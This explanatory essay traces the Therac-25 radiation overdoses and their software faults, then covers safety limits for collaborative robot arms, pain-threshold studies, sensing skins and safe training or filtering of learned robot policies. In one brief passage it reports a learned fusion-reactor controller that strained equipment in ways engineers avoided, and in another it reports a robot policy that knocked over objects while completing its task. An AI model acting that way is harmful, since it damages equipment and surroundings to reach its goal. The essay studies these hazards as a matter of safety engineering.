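1. The set-up task read the first entry, loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
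2. A subroutine ran several times during this wait and was supposed to catch any edits. It checked for them only while a certain flag was set, but it cleared that flag at the end of its first run, so it missed every later edit.
3. The operator changed the mode to electrons. A different task read the new entry and turned the turntable to the electron position.
4. When the magnets were ready, the set-up task checked whether data entry was complete. The variable it read showed only that the cursor had reached the bottom line at some point, so the program went ahead with the X-ray settings.

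No part of the program compared the beam settings with the turntable position. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

The machine stopped almost at once and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's documents explained only as a "dose input 2" error. The intense beam had overwhelmed the radiation detectors, so the display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested. The machine treated the fault as a minor pause that the operator could clear with one key. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She pressed the key, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help, and he died five months later.

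One software safeguard did react, shutting off the beam after three high readings in a row, which took about 300 milliseconds. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, compared with about 200 rads in a typical single treatment.

Three weeks later the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that he had to type fast.

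### A counter that returned to zero

The second known fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to check how the patient was lying. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back for treatment.

While the machine was getting ready, a set-up routine ran hundreds of times, each time adding one to a variable called Class3. Another task checked the turntable position only if Class3 was not zero. But Class3 was a single byte, which can hold nothing above 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator gave the command at just that moment, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path and neither the target nor the scanning magnets in place.

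According to the sidebar *Therac-25 software development and design*, the program started its tasks every tenth of a second. If the set-up routine ran once in each cycle, the counter reached zero every 25.6 seconds and stayed there for a tenth of a second. A command given at a random moment would have a 1 in 256 chance of skipping the check. An engineer who repeated the procedure 100 times would have about a 68 per cent chance of never seeing the fault, and AECL's engineers did at first find the machine working perfectly.

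The repair was simple. AECL changed the program to give Class3 a fixed value other than zero on each pass instead of adding one.

### Six overdoses and the maker's replies

The doses below are estimates. When different clinics simulated the faults, their results varied enormously.

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
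| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Unknown, possibly the counter |
| December 1985, Yakima | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Needed surgery and skin grafts; survived | Unknown |
| March 1986, Tyler | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months | Quick edit |
| April 1986, Tyler | 4,000 to 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks | Quick edit |
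| January 1987, Yakima | 8,000 to 10,000 | Was terminally ill; died in April of complications from the overdose | Counter |

After the first accident, the physicist at the Marietta hospital asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later the company's engineers told him it could not.

AECL investigated the Hamilton accident but could not reproduce it. It suspected one of the turntable switches, redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. A consultant hired by the clinic recommended a separate sensor to measure the turntable's position without the computer. Canada's radiation regulator also asked for an independent interlock, but AECL did not install one.

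Yakima's physicist later wrote that, because of the claimed improvement, the staff had not believed the machine could be at fault in the next accident. AECL told them in writing that the Therac-25 could not have caused the burn and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. Hager said the company also told him after the first Tyler accident that it knew of no overdoses.

After the quick-edit fault was discovered, AECL first wrote to hospitals, telling them to remove the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter explained neither the defect nor the danger. After the second Yakima overdose, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine, and this advice lasted until August 1987.

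The final correction plan, of July 1987, fixed both known faults and made many other changes to the software. It also added protection that didn't depend on the software, including a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. A sensor on the turntable let operators see its exact position, and new interlocks kept the X-ray beam off unless the target and flattener were in place. After any dose-related interruption, operators had to re-enter all the treatment data.

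AECL also paid an outside consultant to inspect the code. The consultant found no faulty path in the parts that controlled beam scanning and energy selection, but the code was too complex for this result to give much confidence. The company therefore decided to add hardware interlocks for both functions.

### The same fault behind an interlock

The Therac-20's software also contained the quick-edit fault. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. After the Tyler accidents, he experimented with the students' unusual ways of editing and traced the shutdowns to the same error. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt.

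The same software error killed patients on the Therac-25 but was only a nuisance on the Therac-20, which is strong evidence for independent hardware interlocks. This evidence covers only the quick-edit fault and does not show that the Therac-20's hardware would have caught every error in the Therac-25's program.

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) compares formal models of the Therac-20 and Therac-25 and finds the Therac-20 strictly more robust to operators' mistakes. That result adds little to Borger's discovery, because the modellers included the interlocks only in the Therac-20 model. The paper also shows that a change to the software alone removes the race condition. This is the best argument for doing without hardware interlocks, but such a change protects only against a fault that someone has already found. The second Yakima overdose came from a different fault,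 nine months after AECL had learned of the race condition.

Interlocks can also hide the software faults they protect against. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) argues that the Therac-20's clean record made its software look free of faults, which encouraged its reuse without the hardware interlocks. But AECL may not have considered that record, since its quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines. If someone had investigated the blown fuses earlier, they might have found the error before it hurt anyone.

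### What one bug cannot explain

A single race condition cannot fully explain the accidents, because the counter fault was a separate error and nobody knows what caused the first three overdoses. People writing about the accidents still tend to look for one cause. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), for example, calls a race condition "the root cause", although it also mentions the missing hardware and the lack of systematic analysis.

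Leveson and Turner warn that there is always another software bug, so repairing each one as it appears will not make a machine safe. They also blame overconfidence in the software, poor engineering practice, unrealistic risk estimates and the lack of a procedure for following up reported incidents. A proper investigation of the Marietta overdose might have prevented the other five, even without hardware interlocks.

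A working hardware interlock could have protected the first patient the Therac-25 injured, whereas better incident reporting would have helped only after that injury.

Hardware fails as well. When AECL examined the turntable after the Hamilton accident, it found that a single broken connection could give the computer an ambiguous reading of the turntable's position. The locking pin could also engage while the turntable was well out of place. Leveson and Turner's case for hardware is that it usually fails in fewer ways than software, which makes its failures easier to protect against.

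An interlock also has to sense the condition that makes the machine dangerous. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents, which already included the single-pulse circuit, would have prevented the second Yakima overdose. This is doubtful because the circuit relied on radiation detectors, and the turntable's mirror position had none. Within weeks the FDA demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable itself.

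### From readable code to trained networks

A robot whose only safeguard is its learned policy has the same weakness as the Therac-25. The usual remedy is a separate safety controller.

Long safe use can also mislead people about a software safety policy, as it did about the Therac-25's software. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that the program worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. AECL took this reliability as proof of safety, and also cited 2,700 hours of use. Even if those hours had been free of dangerous failures and typical of later use, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that such failures happened less than once in about 900 hours on average.

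Typical use is hard to guarantee because people change how they use a machine as they gain experience. The operator in Tyler set off the fault after she had become fast at her job. Someone who lives with an assistive robot will also learn shortcuts that its developers never tested.

Reusing software carries a similar risk. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting. By the same reasoning, a policy with a good record on a weak, force-limited arm may be dangerous on a stronger arm that has no force limit.

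Frequent stops made the operators less cautious. One clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and the Tyler operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. A carer who has to restart a feeding robot many times a day could easily learn to restart it without looking.

The comparison doesn't hold when engineers need to find out why something went wrong. The Therac-25's code was badly documented, but people could read it, follow the counter from 255 to zero and change the instruction responsible. Automated tools can do some of this work. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) applies one to a small model of the machine and finds that pressing "enter" repeatedly is harmless, while changing the mode can lead to an overdose. The researchers already knew about the accidents, so the result shows that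 such a fault can be traced, but not that the tool would have found it in the original program.

A learned policy has no such instruction to correct. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how researchers trained a controller for the magnets of an experimental fusion reactor. The controller learned to use some auxiliary coils in a way that strained the equipment and that human engineers knew to avoid. The team removed its access to those coils and retrained it. They didn't have to work out which of the network's internal values had caused the behaviour, but they did have to recognise the problem and be able to do without the coils.

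Robot developers have one advantage over AECL, whose machine had too little memory to keep a detailed record of each treatment. A modern robot can store its camera images and commands, so engineers can replay an accident even if they cannot fully explain why the neural network produced those commands.

The Therac-25 was easier to make safe than most robots. A switch could detect its worst hazard, a mismatch between the turntable's position and the beam, and turning off the beam ended the danger to the patient.

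## Factory arms that share space with workers

How dangerous a factory arm is depends on how fast it is moving, what it is holding and how close people are. All of these change as it works, so no single switch could show whether it is dangerous. A fence avoids the problem by keeping people out. Where workers and an arm have to share a space, engineers mainly use two methods. Speed and separation monitoring stops the arm before it can reach anyone. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too gentle to cause injury.

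Both methods became established through ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, now includes most of the specification's requirements. Either method counts as a physical interlock, in the broad sense, if a separate safety-rated controller enforces it. The limits then hold whatever motion the task program commands.

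### Stopping before contact

In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor such as a laser scanner measures how far away the nearest person is. The arm has to slow down or stop before that gap becomes shorter than the protective separation distance. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

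- Sh is how far the person can move before the arm has stopped.
- Sr is how far the arm travels while the system is still reacting.
- Ss is the arm's braking distance.
- C is the intrusion allowance, which covers how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it.
- Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second, the speed engineers assume when the system doesn't measure walking speed. The arm is moving towards the person at 1.0 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows at a constant rate, stopping after another 0.3 seconds. The person keeps walking for those 0.4 seconds and covers 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking, because its average speed during braking is half its starting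 speed.

The right-hand column of the table repeats the sum for a system that needs a full second to react.

| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 2.08 m |
| Arm's travel while the system reacts | 0.10 m | 1.00 m |
| Arm's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total before the allowances | 0.89 m | 3.23 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the distance required between the person and the arm, because both keep moving at full speed until the system reacts. Better brakes cannot make up for slow perception, since even an arm that stopped instantly would need 2.6 metres if the system took a second to react. As the reaction time rises to a second, the circle of floor that has to stay clear grows from about 2.5 to 33 square metres, not counting the arm's own reach. Laser scanners react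 well within a second, but a large neural network that interprets camera images may not.

The allowances can add much more. A scanner near the floor detects ankles, so a person may already be reaching forward when it first detects them.

A slower arm can work closer to people. With the 0.1-second system and the same brakes, an arm half a metre from a person could move at about 0.5 metres per second. At 16 centimetres it would have to be stationary, because the person could cover that distance before the system reacted. With a reaction time of one second, that distance would be 1.6 metres. Separation monitoring therefore suits a robot that loads a machine while people walk past, but it cannot be used for the last part of any task that ends with the robot touching someone.

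The method also causes unnecessary stops. Other robots and automated vehicles sometimes have to enter an arm's workspace to deliver parts, and a sensor that can't distinguish them from people has to stop the arm each time.

### Making contact gentle

An arm with power and force limiting may touch a person as long as the contact stays below the limit for each body part. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, distinguishes clamping, in which the robot traps a body part against something and keeps pressing, from free impact, in which the robot bumps into a body part that can move away.

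Each kind of contact has a force limit and a pressure limit, and the robot has to stay within both. The pressure limit matters most for edges and corners, which concentrate the load on a small patch of skin. Broad or padded surfaces may hardly hurt the skin but can still strain deeper tissue or knock a person over, so the force limit matters most for them. The table gives the clamping limits adopted by ISO/TS 15066 and the stiffness of each body region. For regions with several measuring points, it gives the pressure limits as a range.

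| Body region | Force limit (newtons) | Pressure limit (newtons per cm²) | Stiffness (newtons per mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | 150 |
| Face | 65 | 110 | 75 |
| Neck | 150 | 140–210 | 50 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160–210 | 35 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 25 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 10 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 210 | 25 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 190–220 | 30 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 180–190 | 40 |
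| Hand and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 75 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 220–250 | 50 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 210–220 | 60 |

The limits are twice as high for brief impacts, except on the skull, forehead and face. A force of 140 newtons is roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. DGUV advises designers to rule out any contact with the head and says that contact with the eyes or larynx must never occur.

A simple model converts a force limit into a permitted speed. It treats the body part as a spring that absorbs all the energy of the collision:

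v = F / √(μk)

Here v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and μ is the reduced mass of the body part and the robot, given by 1/μ = 1/(mass of the body part) + 1/(effective mass of the robot). The formula follows from setting the energy of the collision, ½μv², equal to the energy stored in the compressed spring, F²/2k.

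The example below uses the force and stiffness values from the table, with assumed effective masses of 10 kilograms for the robot arm, 0.6 kilograms for the worker's hand and 40 kilograms for the worker's chest.

| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit for a brief impact | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness | 75,000 N/m | 25,000 N/m |
| Reduced mass | 0.57 kg | 8 kg |
| Permitted speed | 1.36 m/s | 0.63 m/s |

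The robot arm may hit the hand at more than twice the speed allowed for the chest, even though the force limit is the same for both and the hand is stiffer. The hand is so light that the arm pushes it aside before much force builds up. For the same reason, a heavier robot makes little difference to the speed limit for the hand. If the robot's effective mass is 50 kilograms, the permitted speed falls only to 1.33 metres per second for the hand, but to 0.38 for the chest.

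A hand lying on a table can't move aside, so the arm's whole effective mass contributes to the force of the impact. In the same model, the force would reach 280 newtons at only 0.32 metres per second, and the arm would also have to reduce its force to 140 newtons or less after the first peak. DGUV finds that clamped hands and forearms usually determine how a system must be designed.

The allowed speeds are lower still for the head. With the face's 65-newton limit and a head mass of 4.5 kilograms, the formula gives a maximum arm speed of about 0.13 metres per second. At that speed, the arm would take nearly four seconds to cover half a metre.

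The model also shows that a stop can do little once an impact has begun. The force would peak about 4 milliseconds after contact with the hand and 28 milliseconds after contact with the chest. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, measured average times to peak force of 29 to 41 milliseconds when they swung a weight into volunteers' upper arms and thighs. An arm that took 100 milliseconds to react would still be moving at full speed when the force peaked. Protection in free impacts therefore depends on the speed limit in effect before the collision. Detecting contact matters more in clamping, where an arm that did not detect it would keep pushing.

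The formula is an approximation because real tissue absorbs energy and stiffens as it compresses. Engineers therefore test the finished installation by fixing an instrument with a spring and a pressure sensor where a person might be hit or trapped, then running the robot into it. Under the test rules, a software speed or force limit counts only if it is a safety function. Engineers have to switch off any other limit for the measurement or assume the worst values the robot could reach.

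On a well-planned production line, a few measurements of contact force may be enough because the arm repeats the same programmed paths. DGUV lists program changes, worn joints and replaced parts as reasons the forces may later change. If a learned policy works out a new path each time, the possible contacts can't be reduced to a short list to measure, so the safety limits have to hold for any movement the policy might produce.

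### Volunteers and their pain

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a metal square, 14 millimetres wide with rounded edges, against 29 places on the bodies of 100 volunteers, who reported when the pressure began to hurt. The limit for each place is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below it.

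The force limits have a weaker basis. The insurers' research institute drew them from a review of 180 publications, looking for forces too small to cause even minor injuries. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, note that nobody had verified these limits in experiments on people. The stiffness values came from the same review, so the permitted speeds calculated above depend on two sets of untested numbers.

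Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) tried to supply better limits in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. They recruited 112 volunteers. To imitate clamping, an operator slowly cranked a probe into the volunteer's body until the volunteer released it with a switch at the first sign of pain. To imitate impacts, the researchers swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms into the volunteer, usually raising its speed by 0.05 metres per second at a time until the volunteer said it hurt. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before the blow.

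For blunt contact, the impact limits were 1.1 to 2.7 times as high as the clamping limits, depending on the part of the body. The standard practice of doubling the clamping limit to set the impact limit is therefore too generous for some parts and too strict for others. Pain thresholds also differed between men and women in many parts of the body. The proposed limits assume a workforce that is 70 per cent male, so for a group with more women they would be somewhat too high wherever women feel pain sooner.

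The researchers also doubted the Mainz pressures. They repeated the clamping test on a control group of 11 people and found that the Mainz values were, on average, nearly three times as high as their own. For the abdomen, the Mainz team had reported 335 newtons per square centimetre at the upper end of its results. With the probe used, that pressure should correspond to a force of about 335 newtons, but the team had recorded only 36. The control group was small, but Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* and got results much closer to the control group's. Some of the pressure limits now in use may therefore be too high.

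Other findings suggest that limits based on pain leave a wide margin before injury. In early studies, bruising or swelling began at about three times the load that first caused pain. Behrens and colleagues ask whether preventing pain, and not just injury, justifies making robots so slow. That question is reasonable in a factory, but less so for someone whose skin tears easily, because the threefold margin comes from studies of healthy people.

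All these studies left out people in poor health. Behrens and colleagues accepted only people of working age and excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 healthy men in their twenties and excluded people with diabetes, stroke, and nervous or musculoskeletal disease, among other conditions. The exclusions protected the volunteers, but many people who need a robot's help have one of these conditions. Some of them feel less pain than healthy people, so they could not rely on pain to notice an injury.

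The 2024 impact trial tested only the upper arm and thigh, in 37 men aged 19 to 32. The researchers left out the hand because its bones break easily, although it is the part of a worker's body most likely to be in a robot's path.

Accident records would be a better test of force-limited arms than volunteers' pain, but they rarely identify the type of arm. DGUV drew partly on accidents its expert committee had gathered, but its guide gives no count of them. In the laboratory, none of the tests by Behrens and colleagues caused even slight skin damage, and the 2024 trial produced reddened skin in two of 148 cases and no bruises. Within the range tested, these results support the idea that pain comes well before injury in healthy adults, but they can't be used to estimate how often a badly configured arm exceeds its limits at work.

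### Blades and needles

Force limiting relies on whatever touches the person being reasonably blunt. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea, who was responsible for technical compliance at Universal Robots, asked at a 2016 safety conference whether an inherently weak or force-limited robot is acceptable if its job is to handle a knife.

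Limiting a robot arm's force usually doesn't make a sharp tool safe near people, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two centimetres of a blade with an edge a tenth of a millimetre wide rest on the back of a hand. The contact area is 0.02 square centimetres. At the lowest pressure limit for the hand, 190 newtons per square centimetre, the robot could press with only 3.8 newtons, about the weight of two apples. For a needle with a tip of a tenth of a square millimetre, the limit would be about 0.2 newtons. An arm set to stop at 140 newtons would push either one deep into the hand without exceeding its force limit.

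Even these tiny forces may be too high. The pressure limits come from tests that pressed a flat, rounded probe, almost two square centimetres in area, straight into the skin, whereas a blade also cuts by sliding. Behrens and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 does not permit sharp shapes on the surface of a robot that works by force limiting.

A robot that uses a blade near people therefore needs a different safeguard for it. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* describes an arm with limits on joint speed and torque that must also stay within a region above the cutting board. This boundary protects people standing beside the board, but not a hand placed on it. Other options are to cover the blade until the arm reaches the workpiece or to stop the arm before anyone comes within reach.

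A force-limited arm is more dangerous when it holds a fork than when it holds a sponge, even with the same motors and safety settings. The safety controller measures force and speed, but it usually has no information about what is in the gripper.

### Skins that sense people

Most force-limited arms detect contact indirectly, from torque sensors in the joints or from the current the motors draw. A robot skin has sensors on the arm's surface that can directly detect a touch or a person's approach. These skins are the closest equivalent to the sensing system in a flesh-sensing saw.

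A capacitive skin consists of electrodes under the arm's outer shell. Each electrode creates a weak electric field, which changes when a human body comes near because the body conducts electricity. SawStop's brake also measures capacitance but needs contact with the blade. The skin works more like Felder's saw, which detects a hand before it touches the blade.

The field weakens quickly with distance, so capacitive skins usually have a range of only centimetres. That is enough for a slow arm if the person stays still. If the skin reacts in 20 milliseconds and the arm brakes as hard as in the separation example, a range of 5 centimetres lets an arm moving at about 0.5 metres per second stop before contact, and a range of 20 centimetres does the same at about 1.1 metres per second. But a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 5 centimetres in about 30 milliseconds, so it would reach the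 arm before the arm stopped. The collision would be milder because the arm would already be slowing down, but the designer would still have to limit its force.

Larger electrodes extend the range but locate the person less precisely and pick up more of the surroundings. Metal machinery, wet objects and even the robot's own forearm can change the field much as a hand does. Engineers can record the normal signal along a fixed path and subtract it, which works in a factory where nothing moves unexpectedly. In a kitchen, a metal pan left on the worktop may trigger the skin as a person would. Raising the threshold would prevent that false alarm but shorten the range for detecting real hands. The saw has a similar trade-off with wet wood, but a false alarm on the robot delays its user by a few seconds instead of using up a brake cartridge.

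A tactile skin responds to pressure. It may be a sealed cushion with an air pressure sensor inside, or foam whose electrical resistance changes when something squeezes it. It detects a person only on contact, but its thickness gives the arm some room to stop. With the same reaction time and brakes, an arm moving at 0.3 metres per second would stop within a pad that compresses by 2 centimetres. At 0.5 metres per second it would need almost 5 centimetres, so the hard shell beneath that pad would reach the person before the arm stopped. The padding also spreads the force over a larger area, which lowers the pressure even if the sensor fails.

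Tactile skins are less prone to errors from metal or moisture, but they can't distinguish flesh from other materials. A cardboard box and a shoulder produce the same signal if they press equally hard.

Both kinds of sensor are difficult to fit over every part of a robot that could hit someone. A table saw's blade is both the dangerous part and the sensor, so it has no blind spots. On a robot, designers can cover the long, smooth links fairly easily, but folding joints and gripper fingers are much harder to cover. The object in the gripper usually has no sensor, and it is often the first thing to reach a person. Joint torque sensors can detect a push anywhere on the arm or the object, but only after contact and with less sensitivity.

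Touch-sensing skin costs more as it covers more of the arm. Designers have to shape it for each model of arm, wire it through moving joints and test every patch continuously, because a dead patch looks the same as one that nobody is touching. The expense is easier to justify on an arm that would otherwise need a fence or have to run very slowly.

For assistive robots, a skin made of separate patches has an advantage over one overall force limit. The controller could permit expected contact at the gripper while the robot washes a patient and still stop the arm if its elbow pressed against the patient's chest. Someone would have to decide which patches to ignore during each task. If the planning program made that decision, the skin would no longer be fully independent of that program.

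### What the 2025 standard changed

The revision of ISO 10218 lengthened the first part, on robots themselves, from 50 to 95 pages and the second, on complete installations, from 72 to 223, according to Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard*.

Much of the added length in the second part concerns people and robots sharing a space. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because ISO holds that only an application (the robot with its tool, workpiece and task) can be shown to be collaborative. This largely answers Nelson Shea's question about the knife. A manufacturer can't sell an arm as generally safe around people, because its safety depends on what the buyer attaches to it.

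The new edition puts the separation distance in a normative annex, which anyone claiming to meet the standard has to follow, and the contact limits in an informative annex, which offers guidance. Treating the contact limits as guidance seems appropriate given how uncertain the pain data are, and it makes the limits easier to replace when better ones arrive.

ISO/TS 15066 described four methods of collaboration. The two not yet mentioned were hand guiding, in which a worker steers the arm directly, and a monitored stop, in which the arm stands still while someone is in its workspace. In *New standards for industrial robots*, Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) note that the monitored stop no longer counts as collaboration. Monitored standstill remains in the standard as a safety function.

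The 2011 edition required safety functions in general to meet reliability performance level d, with an architecture that tolerates any single fault. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that each function now has its own default level. Protective stops and the reduced-speed limit of 250 millimetres per second stay at level d, while emergency stops need only level c. A designer who chooses a different level must carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment.

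The new edition also creates a category, Class I, for very weak robots. A Class I arm must have no more than 10 kilograms of moving parts, move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, and exert no more than 50 newtons of force. These must be physical limits of the machine, not settings in its safety controller. Its safety functions need only meet performance level b, which allows ten times as many dangerous failures as level d.

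The lower requirement follows the usual order of safety measures, in which a harmless design is better than a guard. A force of 50 newtons is below every force limit in the table above, including the 65 newtons for the face. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that it produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre on the smallest contact area in the standard's test, half a square centimetre, which is also below every pressure limit. But the same robot could press a blade in its gripper with 13 times the 3.8 newtons calculated earlier.

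Ferraro and colleagues point out that a level b robot can limit the safety level of the whole installation. If a protective stop depends on both the robot at level b and a gripper at level c, and the exact failure rates are unknown, the combined function reaches level b at most. An engineer who needs level d would have to improve the robot's safety circuit or add an independent safeguard.

The European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions. Manufacturers who follow them can now presume that their robots meet the Machinery Directive safety requirements that the standards cover.

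The standard does not cover assistive robots. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots, aids for people with physical impairments, service robots used among the public and household products. The second part assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult. The developer of a wheelchair-mounted arm can still use the formulas, but the contact limits describe healthy people of working age. A factory worker who dislikes a robot's touch can also usually step back, which a wheelchair user may be unable to do.

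## Training a robot policy to be safe, or filtering its commands

A learned policy has no built-in equivalent of a factory arm's safety-rated speed and force limits. Developers usually first train it to imitate human demonstrations, and if few of these show how to steer around an obstacle, the policy may drive the arm straight into one. Developers can train the policy further, with penalties for dangerous behaviour, until it seldom proposes a dangerous motion. Or they can leave the policy unchanged and put a safety filter between it and the motors.

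### Penalties during training

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. The policy attempts a task many times and earns a numerical reward for succeeding, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The researchers added a second number, a cost that counts unsafe events. Training then has to solve a constrained problem:

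maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

Here π is the policy, J_r is its average total reward per attempt, J_c is its average total cost, and b is the cost budget. Later events count slightly less in both totals. Each kind of cost can have its own budget.

To solve the problem, the algorithm combines the two totals into one score, J_r − λJ_c, in which λ acts as a price on unsafe events. After each round it updates the price:

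new λ = old λ + α(J_c − b)

The constant α sets how quickly the penalty weight changes. While the policy exceeds its safety limit, the weight rises and safety dominates training. Once the policy is within the limit, the weight falls and task performance counts for more. With a fixed penalty, developers would have to guess the right weight in advance. In the researchers' tests, the adjustable weight gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same limit.

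The policy incurs a cost for five kinds of event:

- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck in a tight space or keeps hitting its sides.
- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but that is now out of view.
- **Fragile collections:** while handling one object, it disturbs breakable things nearby.
- **Critical points:** it dislodges something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
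- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something it should always avoid, such as a lit stove.

Every violation counts as 1, however serious it is, so bumping into a wall is weighted the same as knocking down a knife. None of the five violation categories covers contact with a person.

A video on the *SafeVLA* project page shows why task success alone is a poor measure of a robot policy. A simulated robot without the safety training completed its task of finding and picking up a bowl, but it also pushed a cooler across the floor, scattered billiard balls and repeatedly hit a drawer with its arm.

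Zhang and colleagues trained their policy in simulated houses drawn from a collection of 150,000 layouts. They compared it with FLaRe, a method that further trains the same starting policy for task success only.

| Simulated task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per attempt, FLaRe | Cost per attempt, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
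| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell by 84 per cent, while the success rate rose by about 3 percentage points on average. Safety and success can improve together because a robot that keeps colliding often fails at its task. With FLaRe, attempts with higher costs were more likely to fail.

The SafeVLA policy still caused about eight violations per attempt on the hardest task. The training objective allows this because the researchers limited average violations to 20 per cent of FLaRe's final level, or about 2.3 per attempt for finding an object. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy can meet it with many clean attempts and a few very bad ones.

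Nearly all the improvement came from fewer collisions in corners and blind spots. Violations involving dangerous equipment were rarer with SafeVLA than with the starting policy, but more common than with FLaRe (0.065 per attempt, compared with 0.020). If this breakdown covers 200 attempts, as the object-finding test did, SafeVLA had 13 of these violations and FLaRe had 4. The numbers are small, but they show that violations in one of the more serious categories can increase even when the total falls.

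The learned caution carried over to unfamiliar situations, though not fully. When the researchers gave the robots tasks they could not complete, the SafeVLA policy averaged a cost of 2.2 per attempt, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. Changing the colours of floors, walls and other surfaces does not make a room more dangerous, but it raised SafeVLA's cost for picking up an object from 0.4 to 1.8, still well below FLaRe's 7.1 in ordinary rooms.

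*ShieldVLA* (2026) addresses the weakness of penalising only an average by training an extra network to estimate from images whether the robot is still in a region where it can stay safe. Training focuses on the task within that region and on recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, the method reduced the safety penalty by an average of 57 per cent compared with SafeVLA. However, the estimate is also learned, so nothing outside the networks enforces the limit when the robot is running.

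### A speed limit that depends on distance

Most filters for VLAs enforce their limits with a control barrier function, a formula that measures how much safety margin is left. The method predates VLAs. The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) cites work on collision avoidance for fixed-wing aircraft and on coordinating teams of robots.

Suppose a robot's hand moves straight towards a person who is standing still, and it has to stay at least 0.2 metres away. If d is the distance between them, the margin is h = d − 0.2. It is positive while the robot is far enough away and zero at the limit. The filter allows the margin to shrink only in proportion to its size:

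rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The engineer chooses the gain γ. With a gain of 2 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 2 × (d − 0.2) metres per second.

| Distance to the person | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 |

A robot that always approaches at the highest permitted speed halves its margin about every 0.35 seconds, so it gets ever closer to the 0.2-metre limit but never crosses it. A higher gain lets it approach faster and brake later. With a gain of 5, it could approach at 1.5 metres per second when half a metre away.

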